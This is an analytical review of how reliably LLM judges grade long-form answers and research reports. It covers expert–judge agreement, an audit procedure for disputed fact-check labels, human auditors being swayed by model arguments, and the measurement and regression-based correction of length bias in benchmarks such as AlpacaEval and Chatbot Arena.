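On the random questions, two annotators agreed on 55.0% of pairs. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one annotator declared a tie and the other picked a winner. They write that half credit for these cases would raise agreement to 82.9%, but it could raise agreement to at most 77.5%, because the annotators disagreed on only 45% of pairs. Perhaps the higher figure gives full credit for these cases or leaves them out. Either way, the annotators would have picked opposite winners in only about 11% to 17% of pairs, and most of their disagreement would be over whether either report was better.

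An overall ranking also doesn't show what an expert was looking for. In the near-expert setting, Hwang and colleagues found that the judge's coverage score matched the experts' overall preference on 25.0% of pairs, but matched their ratings of coverage on 58.3%. The score measures coverage moderately well, which a comparison with overall preference alone would not show. When the judge's other scores were also compared with the experts' ratings of the same quality instead of overall preference, agreement rose from 31.7% to 43.3% for relevance but fell from 53.3% to 50.0% for citation precision.

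The experts also cared about different things. One annotator's rankings followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to citation recall. Two experts could therefore agree on every strength and weakness of two reports and still disagree about which is better.

### Whether matching the labels makes a good grader

The ScholarQA-CS2 judge matched the experts' overall preferences on 51.6% of pairs, close to the 55.0% agreement between experts. Other judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave similar results. Hwang and colleagues say this suggests that models agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other.

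A judge's agreement with experts is weak evidence that the judge is right, because experts make mistakes. Measured against the DeepFact specialists' first labels, a checker that was always right would score only 60.8% on the known-answer claims, because it would disagree with every mistaken label, while one that repeated all the specialists' mistakes would score 100%.

Agreement also depends on which answers the experts compare. When Hwang and colleagues recalculated their results for two systems of very different quality, the judge matched the experts on 83.7% of pairs, while the experts matched each other on 73.1%. For the two best systems, the figures were 43.4% and 55.3%. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test with paragraph-length answers from older and mostly small models. In that test, a GPT-4 judge's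 rank correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.23 to 0.72 depending on which model had written the answers. An agreement figure from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how the same judge would do on another.

How often the judge agrees with experts may also depend on how well those experts know the topic. The judge's overall score matched near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs and deep experts' on 57.3%. When the experts rated each quality separately, the average of their ratings matched the judge's score on 66.7% of pairs for near-experts and 58.7% for deep experts. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but can't yet replace someone who knows the topic deeply.

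This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With so few pairs, a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance. The deep-expert setting also had different questions, an extra annotator and a different system in place of Elicit. On relevance, the judge agreed more with the deep experts (54.7%) than with the near-experts (43.3%).

### Ranking systems and grading one report

A judge can rank systems fairly well and still grade individual reports poorly. Hwang and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with experts on both tasks using Kendall's tau. Without ties, tau is the share of pairs that the judge and the experts put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.40 for systems, scored by their averages over many questions, and 0.25 for individual reports. If there were no ties, these values would mean that the judge agreed with the experts on the order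 of 70% of pairs of systems but only about 62% of pairs of reports.

System rankings do better because averaging cancels random errors. Suppose system A is better than system B by $\delta$ points on average, and the difference between the judge's scores for the two systems varies from question to question with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the judge's errors on different questions are independent and roughly normally distributed, the probability that its average over $n$ questions puts A ahead is

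$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta \sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above the mean. If $\delta$ is 0.3 times $\sigma$, the judge puts A ahead 62% of the time on one question and 99.9% of the time over 100 questions. It is no better at judging any single report in the second case.

Averaging over more questions doesn't remove errors that always favour the same system. The judge ranked Elicit second of the six systems, while the experts ranked it fifth. In the final rankings, the judge and the experts disagreed about the order of four of the 15 pairs of systems, and three of those pairs included Elicit.

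Without Elicit, the correlation for systems rises to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues converted all the reports to a common format, which they suspect made Elicit's less appealing to the experts. But dropping the system that causes the most disagreement nearly always raises a correlation, and with only six systems, one swapped pair changes it by 0.13. The result supports using the judge to roughly rank systems that differ clearly in quality, but gives much less support for using it to decide whether to trust a single report.

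### Auditing disputed verdicts

Huang and colleagues responded to their specialists' low accuracy by asking them to review disputes instead of relying on their first labels. They call the procedure audit-then-score:

1. Specialists label every claim, which creates the first version of the benchmark.
2. A claim checker, called the challenger, labels the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict with reasons and evidence.
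3. An auditor compares the reasons on each side and changes the label if the challenger has the stronger case.
4. A program scores the challenger against the revised labels, and the next challenger starts from these.

In the experiment, the specialists audited challenges to their own labels. The first challenger was SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent running on GPT-4.1. The next two were the team's checker, DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 and then on GPT-5. The specialists didn't know how good each challenger was, but the team told them that both their labels and the challengers' verdicts contained errors.

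Accuracy on the known-answer claims rose from 60.8% in the initial round to 80.4% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The specialists labeled all 621 test claims in the initial round, but in the three audits they reviewed only the disputed claims, which numbered 361, 247 and 182. The initial round took nearly two-thirds of their total time.

If auditors review only disputes, they miss claims that the challenger and the current label both get wrong in the same way. The order of the last two steps also favours the challenger. Every challenge the auditor accepts turns a mismatch into a match, so an audit can raise the challenger's score but never lower it. A wrong verdict that persuaded the auditor would raise the score as much as a correct one. DeepFact-Eval later got the highest score on the benchmark it had helped revise.

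### Whether models persuade the auditors

An expert who reads a model's argument may accept it because it is fluent and sounds confident. The expert's labels would then move closer to the model's opinions, and the model's score would rise even if its answers had not improved.

Experiments with non-specialists show this is a real risk. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowd workers to check sentences from Gemini's replies, with various kinds of help from an AI checker. They focused on 280 sentences about which the checker had low confidence. Without help, the workers were right on 71.3% of the sentences the checker judged correctly and 61.5% of those it got wrong. With search results and quoted evidence, they scored 79.3% and 64.0%. When they also saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts, they scored around 85% on the sentences it got right, but did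 significantly worse than unaided workers on those it got wrong.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar difference when people checked details that a model had supposedly extracted from science articles. Participants who saw retrieved passages did about as well as those who had the full article, but those who saw a model's explanation caught fewer errors. The prompt had told the model to justify each answer, so its explanations often defended wrong ones. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), another study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more relied less on the underlying evidence.

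Expertise may not fully protect annotators from being swayed by a judge's verdict. Hwang and colleagues showed their annotators 151 cases in which they had disagreed with the judge about relevance, with the judge's reasons where available. The annotators stood by their own verdict only about 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the judge's verdict more often than deep experts, who were more likely to call the difference subjective. Some of these changes were probably correct, but nobody can say how many because the right answers weren't known.

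The DeepFact specialists had some protection, because they had labelled every claim before seeing a model's verdict. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced overreliance. The planted errors also make it possible to count how often a model misled the specialists. Huang and colleagues published percentages that match the results of the first audit. Converted into numbers of claims, they are:

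| Specialist's first label | Challenger's verdict | Right after the audit | Wrong after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

The specialists did not simply defer to the challenger. Accepting all its verdicts would have made them right on 104 claims (73%), but they were right on 115, more than either they or the challenger had managed alone. They changed their label in 32 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and the challenger was right, but in only 4 of the 23 where they were right and the challenger was wrong. With so few cases, the true rate at which a wrong challenger misleads specialists could be anywhere from about 5% to 39%. The later challengers were stronger and may also have been more persuasive when wrong.

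The planted errors are less informative about the opposite mistake, in which a model persuades a specialist to reject a true claim. Of the 143 claims with known answers, 120 are false, so an auditor who became too suspicious would usually be right about them, and only the 23 true claims could reveal the problem. Rejecting all 143 would give an accuracy only seven points below the final 90.9%. The same suspicion would cause far more errors on the other claims in the test set, since the final labels mark only 27% of them as unsupported.

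Planted errors also have definite answers, while some real disputes depend on judgment. For example, the final label is "inconclusive" for one report's claim that reinforcement learning is the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. No hidden test shows whether a specialist reached such a verdict because of the evidence or because a model's argument was persuasive.

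When the specialists labelled the ordinary claims again a month later, they matched their earlier labels 92.7% of the time. But they could see all the models' verdicts and reasons while relabelling, and an argument that had misled them once could easily have misled them again. A stronger test would use equal numbers of true and false claims with known answers, and have models argue for the wrong verdict on half of the true claims and half of the false ones.

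## What length bias is and how it is measured

Length bias, which many researchers call verbosity bias, is the effect of an answer's length on its score when the content is no better or worse. It is hard to measure because answers that differ in length nearly always differ in content too, and a longer answer often deserves a higher grade because it contains more information.

### Four versions of one answer

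Suppose a judge scores four short summaries of the water utility's report. The last three each add about 15 words to the original.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The utility tested 500 homes, and 4% exceeded the limit for lead. |
| With useful facts | … All the homes over the limit date from before 1950. The utility replaced 300 pipes. |
| With a restatement | … In other words, 20 of the 500 homes were over the limit and 480 were not. |
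| With unsupported claims | … Every home built before 1950 exceeds the limit. The utility replaced 3,000 pipes. |

The version with useful facts deserves a higher score than the original, because the utility's report supports both facts and residents would want to know them. If the version with unsupported claims also gets a higher score, when it deserves a lower one, length may be the reason, but the judge may also have treated the claims as accurate information.

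A reader could work out the restatement from the original, so only a higher score for this version is evidence of length bias alone. But a small change in score is weak evidence, because some readers find "20 of the 500 homes" easier to grasp than "4%" and others dislike reading the same fact twice.

Some definitions of length bias allow the answers to differ in content as well as length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes verbosity bias as a preference for the longer answer even when a shorter one is clearer, better or more accurate. By that definition, a judge that preferred the version with 3,000 pipes would have verbosity bias, even if length didn't affect its choice and it had only failed to check the number. Correcting its scores for length wouldn't help it detect the same error in a short answer.

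Length bias also depends on the kind of padding. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on pairs of answers with equal content. The model chose the longer answer every time when the extra text was a clause that sounded authoritative but added nothing new, but it penalised obvious filler. A test that pads answers only by repeating sentences could therefore miss a judge's preference for authoritative-sounding padding.

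Length bias is also different from the loss of accuracy on long answers that Chen and colleagues found on some LongJudgeBench tasks. A judge that picks between long reports at random is less accurate on them but doesn't favour the longer or the shorter one. A judge with a strong length bias can still score well on a benchmark where the longer answer is usually better.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that automated judges of answers about images similarly tended to favour the more informative answer. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of pairs. They did only slightly better than guessing when it was the wrong one in half of the pairs.

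### Measuring the bias on ordinary answers

The simplest measure of length bias is the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. For each pair of answers A and B, the researcher subtracts the length of B from the length of A and records the verdict as a number, such as 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for a tie. A positive correlation means the judge tends to pick the longer answer.

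This measure needs no human labels, but it can't show why the judge picks longer answers. A judge that rewards only useful facts will have a positive correlation if the better answers tend to be longer. A biased judge can have a correlation of zero if the longer answers tend to be worse and its bias offsets the difference in quality.

The accuracy gap takes quality into account by using labels, usually from people. The researcher separates the pairs in which the better answer is longer from those in which it is shorter, and compares the judge's accuracy on the two groups:

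$$G = \text{Acc}_{\text{better is longer}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{better is shorter}}.$$

A judge that is right on 85% of the first group and 60% of the second has a gap of 0.25. A judge that always matches people has a gap of 0, even if those people like length for its own sake and the judge's choices therefore correlate positively with length. The gap measures how much more the judge favours length than the people who made the labels do.

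In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) proposed this measure after trying a simpler test. They had a small model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 answers to each of three creative writing prompts, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of them in both orders. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The test was inconclusive because the longer answers might really have been better.

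Saito and colleagues then used a dataset in which people had marked the more helpful of two conversations. The gap was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. People also tended to prefer longer answers, but less strongly than the models did. Saito and colleagues warn that the measure doesn't distinguish a slightly longer answer from a much longer one, so they recommend also plotting agreement against the difference in length.

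Mistakes in the labels can also create a gap. Suppose the longer answer really is better in 70% of pairs, and people pick the wrong answer 25% of the time regardless of length. They would then prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A judge that was always right would agree with 87.5% of the labels that favour the longer answer, but with only 56% of those that favour the shorter one, because more of those are mistakes. Its gap would be 0.31, close to GPT-4's, without any length bias.

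These figures are invented, but they show that a gap of this size doesn't prove bias. The difference between GPT-4's gap and GPT-3.5's is better evidence of bias. Random errors by a judge shrink the gap, so if GPT-3.5 was the less accurate judge, label mistakes alone wouldn't explain its larger gap.

The more recent *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) counts errors instead of comparing error rates. The study collected 1.3 million human preferences between answers to questions that need several sentences of explanation. It tested three judges on part of a sample, about 70% of which came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. The table shows which answer each judge chose when it disagreed with people.

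| Judge | Chose the longer answer | Chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 248 | 171 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 248 | 184 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 232 | 199 |

Jahan and colleagues call GPT-4o and Gemini biased towards long answers and Llama nearly balanced. But the counts also depend on how often people preferred the longer answer. Judging by the reported accuracies, the test had about 1,400 pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy gap would be 0.11 if people preferred the longer answer in half of them, 0.24 if they did in 60%, and zero if they did in 41%. The difference between Llama and the other two judges is also small enough that it may be due to chance.

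### Adding only padding

Controlled pairs avoid these problems. The researcher takes an answer, adds text that contributes nothing, and asks the judge to compare the two versions. The test needs no human labels, but it depends on the added text really contributing nothing.

Saito and colleagues describe an early test of length bias from 2023, in which Zheng and colleagues, who created MT-Bench, took answers that contained lists and repeated some of the items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded list more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time. All three models are now obsolete, and repeating list items is a very crude form of padding.

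Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used more natural padding. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions and then expanded them with elaboration but no new facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Five judges compared the versions, with ties allowed, and each received the score

$$b = P(\text{prefers the longer}) - P(\text{prefers the shorter}).$$

With a basic prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Across 50 pairs, Llama chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one, while Claude chose it 6 fewer times. The margin of error for 50 pairs can be as large as 0.28 either way, so the scores for Claude and GPT-4o are consistent with no preference, and the score for Gemini Flash is borderline.

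The construction of the pairs is a bigger problem. In 16 of the 50, the "expansion" was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length. But these expansions probably left something out, so a judge might have a good reason to prefer the longer original.

In the extreme case, a judge might pick the longer version in all 16 of these pairs because it is better. The scores on the other 34 pairs would then be only +0.18 for Llama, +0.12 for Gemini Pro and −0.12 for Gemini Flash. The true scores are probably between these figures and the published ones. Llama and Gemini Pro probably favour padding, but by less than their published scores.

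Another test compared 25 long answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This shows that Claude's and GPT-4o's low scores on padding don't come from a failure to notice missing content. The result is weak evidence about length bias in the other three judges, because the longer answer was also the better one.

The prompt affected the results too. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before deciding, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. A prompt that added a rubric and ran each pair in both orders gave scores of +0.28 for GPT-4o and +0.14 for Claude. The change for Claude may be due to chance, but the one for GPT-4o probably isn't. A padding score therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt, and anyone who changes the prompt should run the test again.

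### The same judges with almost no correlation

Norman and colleagues measured the correlation instead and found almost none. Their 21 judges included all five from the padding experiment. On MT-Bench, the values ranged from 0.0004 for Minimax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that length has become a much smaller practical concern over the past two generations of models, though they caution that they tested only one prompt.

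| Judge | Correlation on MT-Bench | Padding score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Part of the explanation is that MT-Bench answers usually differ in quality, so a mild preference for length changes the verdict only when two answers are close. *AudioJudge* (2025) found a similar pattern with judges of spoken answers. Every model tested tended to prefer the longer of two answers that people had rated as equal, but such ties made up only about 20% of the data, and this preference had little effect on the ranking of the systems.

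This dilution can't easily account for values so close to zero. Of the 400 MT-Bench pairs that Soumik sampled, people called 24% a tie. If Llama's preference for length were 0.44 on those pairs and zero on all the others, its correlation would be about 0.24 × 0.44, or 0.11, around a hundred times the reported value. The preference may be weaker on MT-Bench, where the longer answer usually isn't close to three times as long as the shorter one, but it would have to be far weaker to explain the reported value.

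The low values are more surprising given people's own preferences. The judges agreed with people on about 83% of the pairs that people didn't call a tie. If people had picked the longer answer in 60% of those pairs, a judge whose errors were unrelated to length would have picked it in about 57%. People's preference alone would then give a correlation of about 0.13. The true correlations can be near zero only if people had almost no preference for longer answers on MT-Bench, or if the judges' errors offset that preference.

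The calculation may also have cancelled a real correlation. Norman and colleagues showed each pair to the judge in both orders. Suppose one answer is 100 words longer than the other, and the judge picks it both times. In the original order, the first answer is 100 words longer and wins. After the swap, the first answer is 100 words shorter and loses. Both results count as wins for the longer answer if the program updates both the length difference and the verdict, but they cancel out if it updates only one.

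But if the program keeps the original length difference of +100 and records only which position won, the second result will look like a win for the shorter answer. Pooling the two orders would then give a correlation near zero, however strongly the judge favoured longer answers. Any remaining correlation would be small and would come only from verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places.

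Norman and colleagues' definition of the measure allows either method of calculation, but the size of their values fits the faulty one. With 2,391 pairs and the correct calculation, chance alone would typically move the correlation by about 0.02 in either direction, even for a judge that ignored length. All 21 of their values are within about 0.01 of zero. The faulty calculation would typically leave a remainder of around 0.006 for a judge that changed its verdict on 10% of swapped pairs, which is about the average here.

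For now, the result from Norman and colleagues is weak evidence that length bias has disappeared, because the judges graded the same pairs and a single chance offset could have kept all the values low. The team plans to release every verdict, so other researchers should be able to check.

In the padding experiment, Soumik originally confused an answer's position with its length, and corrected the scores in a later revision. One of the paper's main claims is still that all the judges preferred shorter answers, but the corrected scores contradict this.

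Both experiments used short answers. A judge might be better at spotting a repeated sentence in a short answer than a repeated section in a 7,000-word report, so these scores may not apply to reports.

### Comparing answers of the same length

Another approach is to ask what a judge is rewarding when it prefers a longer answer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, studied this using the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a fixed set of answers. They treat the quality that a judge sees in an answer as the sum of two parts:

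- **Desirability** covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and doesn't depend on length.
- **Information mass** is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They estimate it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the answer contains that the question doesn't already determine.

To test this, Hu and colleagues had a 2023 version of GPT-4 answer the 805 questions in the AlpacaEval benchmark under different instructions. The same model then compared these answers with its ordinary ones. Answers pasted three times in a row lost more often than they won, and answers full of broad, unrelated detail did much worse than the ordinary ones. Detailed answers beat ordinary answers, which beat concise ones.

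Even this old judge didn't favor longer answers that added no information, at least when the padding was crude. It would probably have picked the water summary with useful facts and rejected one that repeated the same sentence three times. The experiment didn't include padding that looks like new information, the kind GPT-4o-mini always picked.

Hu and colleagues also designed AdapAlpaca, a comparison that holds length roughly constant. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each question, one for each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares each answer with the reference in the same range. Other researchers keep the usual reference and use regression to correct the win rates for length afterwards.

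The table shows the win rates, in per cent, that people and GPT-4 gave three kinds of answer. The "enhanced" answers came from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic.

| Answers | People, usual reference | GPT-4, usual reference | People, matched length | GPT-4, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

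With the usual reference, GPT-4 gave detailed answers a win rate 4 points higher than people did, and concise answers a win rate 5 points higher. People disliked the concise answers even more than GPT-4 did, so these results don't show that GPT-4 favoured length more than people did.

Matching the lengths brought GPT-4's preferences to within about one point of people's on all three kinds of answer. It also reduced the enhanced answers' lead over 50%, from 16.7 points to 8.9 among people and from 20.2 to 7.8 with GPT-4 as the judge. Matching therefore removed some of the credit people gave longer answers, along with any bias of the judge. A length-matched comparison shows how well a model uses a given number of words, but not whether it chose a sensible length.

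Comparing equally long answers has the drawback that it can't penalise a reply for being too long. In one of the study's examples, a user asked whether a tweet was offensive, and the model replied with several hundred words, which was far too long for the question. GPT-4 preferred this reply to a shorter one, while people preferred the shorter one. When both answers were long, GPT-4 and people agreed.

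The matching is also only approximate, because a 40-word answer can be compared with a 190-word reference in the same length range. GPT-4 wrote both the concise answers and their references, so the concise answers should win about half the time if nothing else differs. People preferred them only 29.6% of the time. The remaining length differences may explain part of the shortfall, and the instruction to be brief may also have made the answers worse.

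Length-matched comparisons better show how much of a model's improvement depends on length. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimisation, a training method that uses examples of preferred and rejected answers. The training made answers 39% to 45% longer. The smallest model's win rate rose by 4.7 points against the usual reference and 3.2 points at matched length, while the largest model's rose by 8.3 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement remained at matched length, but the usual win rate overstated it.

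### When shorter answers score higher

Length bias can also favor shorter answers. Saito and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Huang, Laban and colleagues (not the DeepFact team) in which GPT-4 graded summaries of news articles. GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries on both faithfulness and coverage. The effect was strong when it scored one summary at a time, but not when it compared two.

The preference for shorter summaries may have been justified on faithfulness, since a longer summary makes more claims and has more chances to get one wrong. It is harder to defend on coverage, because a longer summary should usually cover more of the articles. Neither result isolates length bias, since the summaries differed in content as well as length. But if a judge marks longer texts down without good reason, correcting for the usual bias toward longer texts would lower their scores further and make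 the judge's grades less accurate.

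## Correcting scores for length

Matching answers by length requires a new set of references for each benchmark. Regression takes less work because it uses verdicts the judge has already given. It estimates the effect of length on those verdicts and removes it from the scores.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known correction for length. They corrected a version of AlpacaEval in which GPT-4 Turbo is both the fixed baseline and the judge. For each question, the judge estimates the probability that a model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Developers could raise a model's win rate considerably just by making it wordier.

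The correction asks what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues describe the judge's preference with a logistic regression, which turns a sum of terms into a probability. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and question $x$,

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{\text{sd}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right),$$

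where $\operatorname{logistic}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The three terms are:

- **Model.** $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the judge's general preference for the model over the baseline.
- **Length.** The regression divides the difference in length by the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function flattens large values, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the effect for this model.
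- **Question.** $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the question for the baseline, which might be much better at coding than at other tasks. $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

A first regression on all the models together estimates the difficulty of each question. A second regression then fits the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

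To get the corrected win rate, one sets the length term to zero and averages over the $N$ questions:

$$\text{corrected win rate} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_x \operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

Suppose a model is as good as the baseline, so the model and question terms are both zero, but its answers are one standard deviation longer. If $\phi$ is 0.8, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61. This is the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of winning, so the odds are $e^{0.61}$, or about 1.84 to 1, and the raw win rate is 65%. Setting the length term to zero makes the odds even, so the corrected win rate is 50%. Doubling the difference in length would raise the raw win rate only to 68%.

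### Effects on scores and rankings

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by giving models an extra instruction, either to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information or to answer in as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates in per cent.

| Model | Win rate | Brief | Usual | Wordy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
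| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Corrected | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Corrected | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was more than 40 points higher with the wordy instruction than with the brief one before the correction, and less than 10 points higher after it. Even after the correction, Claude 2.1 gained 5 points from the instruction to give more detail, which was enough to match the score of GPT-4's usual answers.

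After the correction, the instruction to be brief still lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 8 points. If the brief answers left out something useful, that penalty should remain. But the regression may also have underestimated the effect of length, and this test can't distinguish these explanations because the instructions changed the answers' content as well as their length.

The correction also brought the benchmark closer to human rankings. Dubois and colleagues compared it with Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for this increase was 0.07, so chance remains a possible explanation.

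The Arena ranking was not corrected for length at the time, and people often prefer longer answers too. If length had influenced the voters as much as it influenced the judge, removing its effect from the judge's scores would probably have lowered their correlation with the ranking. The correlation rose instead, which suggests that length influenced the judge more than the voters.

The correction moved some models many places in the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%.

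Two simpler corrections did slightly worse than the regression. One gives equal weight to the questions where the model's answer is longer and those where it is shorter. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Their correlations with the Arena ranking were 0.95 and 0.96. Win rates under the three instructions varied by 15% with either method, compared with 10% for the regression and 26% with no correction.

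### Style control for human votes

Arena, as Chatbot Arena is now called, applies the same idea to people's votes. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site at the time, introduced the method in August 2024 under the name "style control". As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, the site ranks models with a Bradley–Terry model, and style control adds terms for the differences in style between the two answers:

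$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \lambda_k z_k\right).$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the logarithms of the models' strengths, $z_k$ is the difference between the answers in feature $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The first version used four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists.

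The length feature is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. It is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Both gaps are 20 tokens, but a reader is much more likely to notice the second.

Length had the largest effect of the four features, and formatting mattered much less. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Testing a judge against human votes therefore does not remove the effect of length.

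In August 2025, Arena made the plain Bradley–Terry model, without style control, the default for its search leaderboard, which ranks models that look things up on the web. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and the default would apply while the team studied the difference. The change implies that style control was the default for ordinary chat. Research reports resemble search answers more than chat replies, so a correction that works for chat may not suit them.

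In May 2026, Arena added two terms to correct for effects unrelated to style. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. The style-controlled ranking is still one of the worked examples in Arena's open-source ranking code.

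Scale AI's ranking of human votes also controls for length, formatting and loading time, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

### Adjusting scores to 1,240 words

Regression can also adjust scores for answers graded individually rather than in pairs. Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *NoeVera* to evaluate a research assistant for engineers who run language models. Two judges from different model families scored its answers and those of rival systems from 0 to 1. For each system, the team fitted a line relating score to the logarithm of answer length, adjusting for task difficulty, and used it to estimate the score at 1,240 words.

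The length adjustment changed scores by less than 0.01 and altered no rankings. With access to a simulator, NoeVera scored 0.80 and the most comparable rival scored 0.62, so the adjustment is too small to matter to NoeVera's lead. The correlation between score and length was also weak, at 0.19.

A small adjustment doesn't prove that the judges ignored length. The adjustment is roughly

$$b\,(\ln 1240 - \overline{\ln L}),$$

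where $b$ is the slope of the line and $\overline{\ln L}$ is the average logarithm of the system's answer lengths. It is small if the slope is small, but also if the answers are already close to 1,240 words. Suppose doubling the length of an answer added 0.05 to its score, and a system's answers were all about 1,400 words long. The adjustment would be only 0.009. Publishing the slope along with the adjusted scores would show readers which explanation applies.

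### The case for correction

The argument for correcting scores depends on four premises:

1. The judge gives longer answers more credit than their content deserves.
2. The length coefficient measures this undeserved credit and little else.
3. People who use the ranking want to know how models compare at equal length.
4. Developers can't easily exploit some other feature once length stops paying.

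Soumik's padding experiment suggested that judges differ in whether they give undeserved credit for length. Regression can handle this variation because a judge that ignores length should get a coefficient near zero, so its scores should barely change. But this only works if the coefficient measures undeserved credit.

A fair judge can produce the same coefficient as a biased one. A model might sometimes add useful facts, as in the longer summary of the water report, which mentions the age of the homes and the 300 replaced pipes. Its answers would be longest where it adds the most facts, and it would win more often there because of those facts. The regression does not separate the effect of the facts from the effect of length, so it could cut a raw win rate of 65% to 50%, as in the earlier example, even though the added facts justified the wins this time.

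Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem. For instance, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and the regression would count some of that improvement as style.

Correcting for length brings the scores closer to human rankings. If the correction had mostly removed credit for useful content, the match should have got worse. This is reasonable evidence for the correction on AlpacaEval's fairly simple questions, the only ones on which Dubois and colleagues tested it. It is much weaker evidence for research reports, which need space to cover their topic. If one report covers six subtopics and another skips the sixth to save words, a length correction could take away some of the credit the first report deserves.

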